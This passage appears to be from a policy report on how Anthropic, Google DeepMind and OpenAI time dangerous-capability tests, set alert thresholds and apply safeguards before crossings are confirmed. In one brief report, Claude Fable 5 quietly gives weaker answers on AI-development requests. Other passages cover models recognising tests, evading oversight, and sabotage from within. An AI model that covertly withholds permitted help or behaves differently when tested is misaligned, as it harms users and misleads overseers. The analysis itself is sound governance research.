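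However, the promise applied from when someone told Anthropic about the weakness, and an attacker may have found it earlier. If Anthropic hears about the jailbreak on day 20 of the attacker's 30 days and takes 15 days, half of the full period, to fix it, the fix arrives on day 35, five days too late. If it takes half of the remaining 10 days instead, the fix arrives on day 25. The policy did not specify which period to halve, and nobody is likely to know when the attacker started.

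Anthropic never had to apply this example, because version 2.0 replaced it before any Claude model needed level 3 safeguards. The new wording required the company to show that it would identify and fix weaknesses quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. It improves on the old example by including the time needed to discover a weakness, but it gives no number.

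### Late tests and weak elicitation

When Anthropic announced version 2.0 in October 2024, it also reported a small number of lapses in following version 1.0. It had completed one set of tests three days late. In a fuller list quoted by the policy archive ConductAtlas, Anthropic measures this delay against the three-month interval. The testers had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks, and the policy was unclear about where to record such a change. On some tests, they might have got slightly better results with standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

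Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its staff had used the three days to improve the tests, the new tasks were more accurate than the placeholders, and the results still put the model far enough below the thresholds. The company also learned that it needed to make the policy more flexible and track its own compliance better.

The delay was almost certainly harmless. Even at 35x a year, effective compute grows by only about 3% in three days, and the margin allowed for 50%. Weak elicitation is a more serious concern. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team called it "significant under-elicitation", which was blunter than the company's own description. The employee agreed that the model was too far from the thresholds for this to matter, which is plausible for the models of that time. But the estimate of that distance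 came from the same tests, so it was probably too large.

### What versions 2.0 to 2.2 changed

Version 2.0 lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It required a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way, which meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment at any time. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

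The formula for missed detections in the previous section shows roughly how much better the tests would have to be to make up for running half as often. If tests run every three months and each catches a model above the alarm level half the time, the mean detection delay is 4.5 months. Tests every six months have the same delay only if each catches the model 80% of the time. If the old tests caught more than two-thirds of such models, even perfect tests every six months would be slower on average. Anthropic published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change shortened or lengthened the delay. The case for fewer tests is stronger if repeated tests tend to miss the same things.

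Anthropic also dropped the 6x buffer because, it explained, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. Testers instead had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with foreseeable improvements in widely accessible techniques, and to forecast informally how much the model would improve before the next assessment. If a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the safeguards were ready.

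The reason is honest, given how loosely the old buffer corresponded to test scores. But without a number, nobody can check whether the buffer is longer than the interval between tests. On Anthropic's estimate of 35x a year, models improve by a factor of 2.4 in three months and 5.9 in six, so a six-month interval would have used up almost all of the old buffer before a test began. The fourfold trigger would not have prompted an earlier test, because version 2.0 counted only gains from the main training run towards it, and at 11.8x a year those come to 3.4x in six months.

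In another respect, version 2.0 was stricter. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to respond when a model passed a test. Under version 2.0, it had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed. It first did so in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Version 2.0 also aimed for testing, deliberation and a decision to be completed within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, though this was not a firm deadline.

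If a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could now use interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker or simpler to put in place. It might block certain responses, switch users to a weaker model for certain subjects, make its monitoring more sensitive, or move the weights to an isolated network. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve these measures and share their plan with the board and the Trust.

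If interim measures were inadequate, the company would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would not train any model of equal or greater ability until the level 3 protections against theft were in place. These instructions are more specific than those the 2023 policy gave for a model already in use. But as one commenter pointed out, interim measures had no time limit, so a company that never met the full standard could rely on them more or less indefinitely.

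The new schedule also caused a dispute over Anthropic's promise to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. The LessWrong post argued that this was weaker than promising an assessment at least every six months, while the Anthropic employee thought the policy already promised that. A third participant noted that the new rule seemed to govern when an assessment starts, whereas the old one had implied a deadline for finishing it. Such a deadline is hard to meet when nobody knows how long the tests will take, which is presumably why Anthropic was three days late. The original poster accepted that Anthropic intended a maximum of six months, but still wanted a commitment clear enough for outsiders to cite when comparing companies.

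The next two versions did not change the triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. It also dropped the promise to define the tests for each level before training a model at the level below. Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it adopted stronger safeguards. Version 2.2, from May 2025, only narrowed the group of insiders that the level 3 security standard had to protect against, shortly before the company first applied that standard.

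### Criticism of the thresholds and outside checks

The most detailed early review was *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared version 1.0 with British government guidance. They did not object to the test intervals and considered monitoring during training reasonably strong. They were less satisfied with monitoring after release, when Anthropic relied on automated detection of harmful use. They wanted people involved as well as software, and suggested round-the-clock security teams at higher levels. Monitoring after release might give the first warning if a model becomes more dangerous between tests because users find new ways to use it.

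Their main objection was that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had met a threshold such as a "significant increase" in risk. They proposed numerical limits from other industries, where regulators' maximum tolerances for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would reach level 4 when AI became the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. One estimate puts the risk of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people, without AI, above 1% a year. AI could therefore add a risk of 1% a year, a hundred times the highest of these tolerances, before a model counted as level 4.

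That is a strong argument that the level 4 threshold was too high, but numerical limits would not make it much easier to tell when a model has crossed one. No test measures a yearly probability of catastrophe, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge that very low probabilities are hard to measure. They present their figures as tentative and would prefer a government or industry body to set the standard.

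They also found that Anthropic had made almost no commitment to inform governments of dangerous results, and that it planned outside checks of its safety measures only from level 4. They wanted outside verification of test results from level 3. They praised the promise to pause and urged other companies to adopt it. Version 2.0 addressed some of these points, though not necessarily because of the review. Anthropic promised to notify part of the US government if a model needed more than level 2 safeguards, and to commission an outside review about once a year. But the reviewers would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

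Other critics thought that version 2.0 had made the thresholds worse. A researcher at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, argued that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with descriptions and was asking the public to "trust us to handle it appropriately". He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience. Someone replied on LessWrong that version 1.0 had never been as precise as he supposed, because its 50% score referred to tasks that Anthropic had always meant to replace. The critic who had complained about red lines withdrew the claim that the old policy had fixed its tests in advance, but still thought that an alarm tied to a test score, however rough, was more objective than a judgement made inside the company.

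Anthropic's evidence that the policy constrained it comes from its announcement of version 3, which replaced this scheme in 2026. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the need to meet the level 3 standard led the company to develop better classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. This supports the idea that a threshold can make a company prepare safeguards in advance, but it doesn't show who checks the company's judgement that a model is still below the threshold.

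Several participants in the LessWrong discussion thought independent audits were the obvious remedy. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation could yet do them, and called such an audit "a fabricated option". Someone from METR conceded that METR could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every major developer, but thought the companies' limited willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. A company could start with a less demanding step, such as letting a METR employee observe its testing from the inside.

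## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way, such as through a cyberattack, if nobody added safeguards. Below each critical level, the company sets an alert threshold, at which it should examine the model more closely and start preparing.

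Google DeepMind based its alert thresholds on the interval between assessments, whereas Anthropic chose a 6x buffer and then set a shorter test interval within it. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says an alert threshold should flag that a model may reach a critical level "before a critical capability assessment is conducted again".

### Setting the alarm by the next test

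To apply this definition, a company has to know how fast its models improve and when it will next test one. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by 4 points a month, and assessments come every three months. A model could gain 12 points before the next assessment, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 68. In general:

highest safe alert threshold = critical level − (monthly progress × months to the next assessment)

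If the rate of progress doubles, the company has to lower the alert threshold to 56 or test every six weeks. If it does neither, a model that scores 67 at one assessment could score 91 at the next.

The definition leaves out the time needed to respond. At the original pace, a model that scores 67 does not trigger the alert, and by the next assessment it scores 79, about a week away from the critical level. A company that needs half a month to test and two months to install safeguards would have to set the alert at 58 to finish in time, or at 36 if the pace of progress doubled. An alert set that low would go off for many models that are far from dangerous.

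The method also assumes that progress is fairly gradual. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), when a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. A sudden gain would break that assumption, so Google also tests after exceptional jumps in ability.

### How the fixed interval disappeared

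When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it promised to test models "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". In Version 1.0, the company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. An alert had to trigger before a model came within one testing interval of a critical level.

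A buffer that size leaves no extra time for the response. By the earlier formula, a company with a three-month interval, a three-month buffer and the response times above has a 17% chance of acting in time, or 75% if it builds the safeguards beforehand. But under Version 1.0, if the safeguards were not ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests. A hold that stopped the model's ability from increasing would raise the 17% to 83%.

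The company planned to have the framework in operation by early 2025. In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped both figures, so the company may never have run a round of tests at the fixed interval. The passage on testing gives no reason for the change. That September, version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) tied assessments to releases and to changes in the model, and version 3.1 added another condition in April 2026.

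| Version | What makes an assessment due | What happens if safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | A sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | The company puts deployment or development on hold, or adds measures such as more precise tests |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and when a model may be exceptionally more capable | The response plan "may" include a hold |
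| 3.0 (September 2025) | A new model's first external release, then new capabilities or a material rise in performance | Deployment waits for a review of the safety argument |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, but only if the change could also undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable | External release waits until an internal body accepts the remaining risk |

Google DeepMind no longer requires capability assessments at fixed calendar intervals. Under version 3.1, it can skip the assessment before a first release if the release is limited to a small group, such as trusted testers, and an internal body accepts the risk. For later versions of a model, staff typically check for material changes at the end of a post-training run, which follows the main training run. They look at the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may run short automated versions of the early-warning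 tests.

If a certain amount of improvement, rather than a date, triggers a new assessment, the buffer has to exceed the largest gain that staff would let pass without one. Faster progress then brings the next assessment forward, and the alert threshold can stay where it is. This is an advantage over a fixed schedule, but Google DeepMind does not specify how large a "material" increase is, so outsiders cannot compare it with the buffer.

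The rule also applies to new versions of a model, but a model's capabilities can improve without a new version, for example when a customer builds a better scaffold or allows a larger token budget. Google DeepMind tries to anticipate these gains by giving models suitable scaffolding and computation during its tests, and it monitors use after release.

The gap between Google's alert thresholds and the critical levels may have shrunk. In May 2025, Google described the thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, but the glossary in version 3.1 places them "marginally earlier". A small gap can be enough if Google assesses its models after every small improvement, but it still leaves less time to install safeguards.

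After an alert, Google DeepMind studies how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Anthropic's first policy allowed a similar correction but required its board to approve it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework does not name anyone who must approve a new alert threshold. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall, but finds the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

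Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, which are easy to mistake for alert thresholds. A tracked level marks an ability that could cause significant but not severe harm and has its own safeguards, whereas an alert threshold is a warning about a critical level.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cyber alert

In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for a critical level called Cyber Uplift 1. A model reaches that level if it helps attackers cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using 2024 AI tools.

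Google estimated this with a new benchmark of 50 challenges from an outside vendor, covering four skills: gathering information about a target, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. Easy challenges were at the level of a college student, medium ones a graduate student, and hard ones an experienced security professional. The company also ran an older set of tasks in which the model must break into a simulated server to retrieve hidden information. Those tasks are relevant to a separate critical level for fully automated attacks.

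| Tests and model version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark, version of 25 March | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| New benchmark, version of 6 May | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| Older tasks, version of 25 March | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

Google concluded that the March version had passed the alert threshold but not reached the critical level, because it still failed most of the hard challenges, which the company considers representative of real attacks. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level.

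Google did not publish the score needed to trigger the alert, so outsiders cannot tell whether 21 solved challenges out of 48 was just above it or far above. The critical level concerns attackers' costs, which these tests did not measure. A skilled attacker could do the hardest steps personally and still save a great deal by leaving the rest to the model. Google acknowledged that automating even part of these skills could reduce the resources an attack needs. Its conclusion is plausible for a model with these scores, but it depends on a judgement about how much attackers would save by using a model that can solve these challenges.

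The response plan was to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. Google named no particular safeguards for the cyber threshold and set no deadline. It did test again, repeating some of the cyber tests on a new version in May, six weeks after the March one. The new version solved 22 challenges instead of 21, and Google again concluded that it was below the critical level.

In the other areas, including biological weapons, Google did not rerun its tests on the May version. The March version had stayed below the alert thresholds in those areas, so the company assumed that six more weeks of work could not take the model to a critical level. In this case, the alert system focused testing where it was most needed. A rule based on three months of fine-tuning might not have required any test so soon.

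The alert system can only cover abilities that Google knows how to test. Google had no dedicated evaluation for a critical level on speeding up AI research. It inferred from the model's poor results on a related benchmark that the model had "likely" not reached that level.

The model card that contains both sets of results is dated 9 May 2025, 45 days after the date in the March version's name and three days after the date in the newer version's name. It revised an earlier card, so the alert may have become public sooner. The card does not date the tests or the decision, so outsiders cannot work out how long either took.

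### Later models and the same alarm

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and that both models were above the cyber alert threshold but below the critical level. Google's response was to "continue to deploy mitigations in this domain".

Once Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold, the threshold could no longer serve as an early warning for later models. Google had to compare each of them with the critical level itself, which is a harder judgement. However, the company had feared that a model would cross the critical level within months, and if its later assessments are right, it had much longer than that to prepare.

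The critical level changed in the meantime, though. Version 3.1 no longer mentions a tenfold cut in attackers' costs. A model now reaches the level if it gives enough help with cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This standard is closer to what people care about but harder to test. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used similar wording for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and described its estimates of the harm as highly uncertain.

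Google gave a stronger warning about Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. According to the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nor could it rule this out for the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight.

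Taken literally, an alert already means that a model is "approaching" a critical level. But Google's response went further than in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google released Argon first to selected cyber defenders and delayed the broad release while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also used monitors that follow the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it mid-task.

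The staged release still left some exposure, because the selected defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without the cyber restrictions, and someone could misuse or steal that version. The public also had to wait until 13 October for Google's account, Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, although Help Net Security had reported the rollout on 1 October.

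The test results may also be less reliable than before. thezvi notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, though the evidence on how much this affects its behaviour is mixed. He also finds the report's table of thresholds confusing. He observes that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. In his view, this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails in one that only wants to look safe.

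### Fixed or flexible timing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's December 2025 study, criticizes leaving so much to a company's discretion. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would score 54%.

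The score for evaluation frequency was 10%. The study criticizes schedules that wait for a jump in ability. Google DeepMind's routine checks after post-training runs partly address this criticism, since staff look for a change instead of waiting for one to become obvious. But whether a full assessment follows depends on a lighter check that relies heavily on general benchmarks. If the lighter check detects 80% of important gains and the full assessment catches 80% of those, the two together catch 64%.

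These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company that tests constantly but promises little would score badly. Companies get credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and the scoring is partly subjective. The standard comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the study. Google DeepMind's low score is therefore weak evidence that it tests too rarely, and better evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

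The study also warns that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The company could therefore plan a response when an alert is triggered, then scale it back before the model reaches the critical level.

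There is still a good case for flexible timing. A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how quickly a model is changing, so a developer may have to fully assess a model that has barely changed but not one that improved greatly last week. Anthropic found that its three-month schedule led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. Because most crossings come with new versions, it also makes sense to test each substantially improved version before release. Google DeepMind can test more often, or lower its alert thresholds, as soon as progress speeds up.

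The weakness is that it only "may" do so. With no maximum interval between assessments, a model that stays in use might never be assessed again, even as its users find better tools to use with it. A company could keep the flexible triggers and add a maximum interval, like Naver's quarterly target. For instance, it could run a full assessment after every material change and at least every six months.

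## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: safeguards applied before a crossing was confirmed

When a test result is ambiguous, a company can keep testing until it knows whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can apply the safeguards first and finish testing later. Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the safeguards first for a major release in 2025. This is called a precautionary determination, meaning that the company treats the threshold as crossed because it cannot rule that out.

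Anthropic's policy had required this since version 2.0. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic warned that there might be a substantial period when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

### Claude Opus 4's test results

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons and compared a model's help with that of the tools available in 2023.

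In its most direct test, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold improvement. The improvement with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 1.53-fold.

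Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, but the company judged this too close to the limit to rule out a crossing. That was sensible, because the groups were small and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. Even if that margin describes the spread between participants, the most favourable of the usual readings, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, so the trial could not distinguish 2.53 from 2.8.

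The trial was even less able to confirm a crossing. Anthropic had set the level for significant additional risk at a ratio of 5, but the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. The alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75.

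The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out the threshold, above 80% indicates a crossing | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
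| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Not achieved |
| General laboratory questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three of four |

Some of these tests were no longer informative, because the older model had already passed the test with images and Anthropic considered the grading of the weapons questions unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model for three days. They found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial also made at least one critical error.

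Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, shows how much judgement the decision involved. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, within the range where Anthropic's criterion called for further evaluation. Its ratio in the planning trial was 1.70, but participants had used an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more tests, did not expect them to change its conclusion, and released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary level 2 safeguards. Both models had results in the uncertain range, but Anthropic decided it could rule out the threshold only for Sonnet 4.

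Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the Opus 4 decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled out that it could help a novice terrorist. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached that conclusion and what biorisk evaluations can show about real attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how an improvement in a written plan translates into real-world ability, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

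### Preparing the safeguards

Anthropic had started work well before it had these results. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, was far enough below the threshold not to need level 3 safeguards, but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After that release, Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It released Opus 4 on 22 May, at most about three months after that decision.

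Some of the work had started earlier. In July 2023, Anthropic had publicly discussed requiring two people to approve access to model weights. Before the launch, it also paid outside researchers to attack its new classifiers, which were then protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and auditors had suggested changes to the first design of its security controls.

The classifiers block a narrow range of dangerous material as it appears, and slower automated monitoring looks for anything they missed. Anthropic planned to fix newly found jailbreaks within days to weeks, depending on their severity. To prevent theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them out under these limits would take a long time, which gives the company time to notice.

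The safeguards were incomplete. The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but at first the classifiers covered only biological ones. The limits on outgoing data were preliminary, and Anthropic expected the whole system to need correction.

Anthropic's policy required it to apply the safeguards once it had concluded that it could not rule out a crossing, although its announcement presented the decision as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allowed. The company had a choice only in the preceding months, when it built the safeguards before it was required to.

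### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, in which it warned that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold for biology. It promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. On 17 July, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and connect to a user's other accounts.

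OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on social media that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In the same thread, also quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, he called ChatGPT agent the first model that OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk.

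The model's tools also made it harder to test. OpenAI pointed out that a model with a browser can look up the answer to a test question, which raises its score without showing that it can solve the problem. Scores could also be too low if the testers had not drawn out the model's full ability. More testing of the same kind would not necessarily have resolved the doubt.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and to withhold detailed instructions on sensitive biology. It used automated monitoring to detect suspicious activity, with human review where necessary, and could suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran outside tests and tried to break the safeguards, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

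OpenAI did not publish a start date for this work, but by June it was running early versions of the safeguards on models below the threshold, such as o3. This let its staff improve the software and fix problems with human review before a model needed these safeguards. It also gave some protection in case OpenAI had underestimated o3.

OpenAI did not explain exactly what triggered the decision. A lack of definitive evidence cannot have been the trigger, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence about o3 either and still classified it as below High. Anthropic's rule is clearer, at least in principle, because it requires an argument that the model is far enough below the threshold. Outsiders could not predict from OpenAI's decision when it would be cautious again.

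In February 2026, OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in that field, again as a precaution.

### How acting on doubt changes the timing

Anthropic observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer when the model is closer to it. A company that waits for a conclusive answer before acting will therefore have the longest delay when it most needs to act.

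The hypothetical company from the earlier calculation, which tests every three months and has a four-month buffer, can illustrate the effect. Suppose that its first results arrive after half a month but are ambiguous, and that a conclusive answer takes three months. It needs two months to build safeguards, or a quarter of a month to switch them on if they already exist. Its chance of acting before the model crosses the threshold is then:

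| Safeguards | When the company acts | Original pace of progress | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built after the alarm | On a conclusive answer | 0% | 0% |
| Built after the alarm | On the first doubt | 50% | 0% |
| Built beforehand | On a conclusive answer | 25% | 0% |
| Built beforehand | On the first doubt | 100% | 42% |

Acting before a crossing is confirmed helps in both cases at the original pace. At the doubled pace, it helps only a company that has already built its safeguards. A company without them can still declare that it is treating the threshold as crossed, but it must then keep the model from users while it builds them.

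Both companies went further than the table assumes, because they began preparing based on a forecast. Anthropic committed to safeguards for its next top model after seeing how the previous one had improved. Such a plan puts safeguards in place from the first day of release, even if the tests miss the crossing, but it does not protect the model during development. Anthropic activated the full level 3 standard at launch, and someone could have stolen the weights before then.

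A precautionary determination also benefits the company commercially. Anthropic released Opus 4 while still assessing whether the model needed level 3 safeguards. If its rules had required a definite answer first, Anthropic would have had to delay the release. Applying the safeguards in exchange for not waiting is reasonable if they work, but it makes their quality more important than the quality of the capability tests.

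### The security standard changed eight days before release

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Previously, the only insiders that Level 3 security did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees working for a foreign government. The new version exempted all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as anyone with continuing access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access.

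Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat at this level comes from many people getting access to an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It thought the relatively few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. Level 3 security also applied to models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, but there the company was mainly concerned about a model sabotaging it from within, which does not require theft.

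Critics objected that Anthropic had lowered the standard just as it was about to apply. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees the definition covered, but it could be a large share if ordinary technical work required such access. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may also be less secure against the criminal groups the standard still covers. The critics also suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it found it could not rule out a crossing.

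No public evidence settles this suspicion. Anthropic might have met the old standard by temporary means that were too expensive to keep up, or it might have fallen short, in which case the policy already allowed for interim measures. Anthropic disclosed the change and its reasons in the policy's changelog.

The reasoning is fairly convincing for biological weapons, where a jailbreak that anyone can use is a more obvious danger than a dishonest engineer. It is weaker for automated research, because a rival that stole a model able to do a researcher's work could use it to speed up its own programme. That risk does not depend on sabotage inside Anthropic.

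Anthropic had dropped another commitment seven weeks before the release, when version 2.1 of its policy removed the promise to define the tests for the next level in advance. The policy did define the next thresholds, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against them, so some critics were wrong to conclude that the company had released a level 3 model without defining level 4 at all. But Anthropic had not yet specified the full safeguards that a model beyond those thresholds would need.

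Both changes show a weakness in acting early under rules that the company can rewrite. A precautionary determination makes the safeguards due sooner, and if they are not ready, the company may find it easier to change the requirements than to meet them. Neither change shows that Opus 4 was dangerously insecure.

### Blocked requests and unfinished tests

These safeguards most immediately burden legitimate users. Anthropic considered it inevitable that its classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests, but expected this to affect little of its traffic. It offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. OpenAI deliberately made its models cautious about virology, immunology and genetic engineering, and planned to give vetted institutions fuller access. A biologist without such access may get less help because of an ability the model might not have. The same problem is likely in cybersecurity,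 where defenders and attackers look for the same software flaws.

Anthropic planned to use complaints about refusals to improve its classifiers, but users cannot complain about a restriction they do not notice. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which quietly gave weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development. That restriction concerned a different field from the 2025 decisions, but hiding any restriction makes it difficult to find out how many legitimate users it affects.

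Switching on the safeguards also reduces the incentive to finish the tests. Anthropic could have removed the safeguards if further testing had shown that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but otherwise they would have stayed in place, and the company set no date for an answer. It had a good reason to move on, because its policy also required it to check that the model did not need level 4 safeguards, and a mistake there would have been more serious. The contents page of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers the update to Opus 4, lists tests to rule out level 4 before "additional" level 3 tests, which suggests that ruling out level 4 became the priority.

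Developers have few past crossings to learn from. If nobody ever establishes whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, its results cannot help them set the next alarm level.

A cautious rule can also make a company less willing to admit doubt. Admitting it disrupts a release little when the safeguards are ready, but may delay the product by months when they are not. The company then has a reason to decide that it can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and outsiders will find that decision hard to check.

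The safeguards can be hard to check too. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and for its detailed disclosures and outside testing. A LessWrong post, *ChatGPT Agent*, was more critical, noting that OpenAI had not said whether the security controls required at the High level were in place. It also described the standard as so vague that outsiders could not have disproved a claim that they were.

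Neither company appears to have announced that it later confirmed or withdrew any of these determinations. Anthropic still called the Opus 4 decision precautionary in a later account of its work on biological risks. The system card for OpenAI's next major model, *GPT-5*, repeats the company's earlier wording about definitive evidence almost exactly.

In 2026, OpenAI was still treating new models as High in biology, including GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card reports scores of 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 55.8% for GPT-5.5 on a test based on real laboratory work. Both models have the same classification, so it no longer indicates which is more capable, or whether either has the ability that the High threshold describes.

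## GPT-6 Astra: a possible crossing found during development

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's earlier precautionary decisions had concerned the High level, where the main safeguards are due at release and the company can delay the release until they are ready. At Critical, its rules also require safeguards during development, so delaying the release was not enough.

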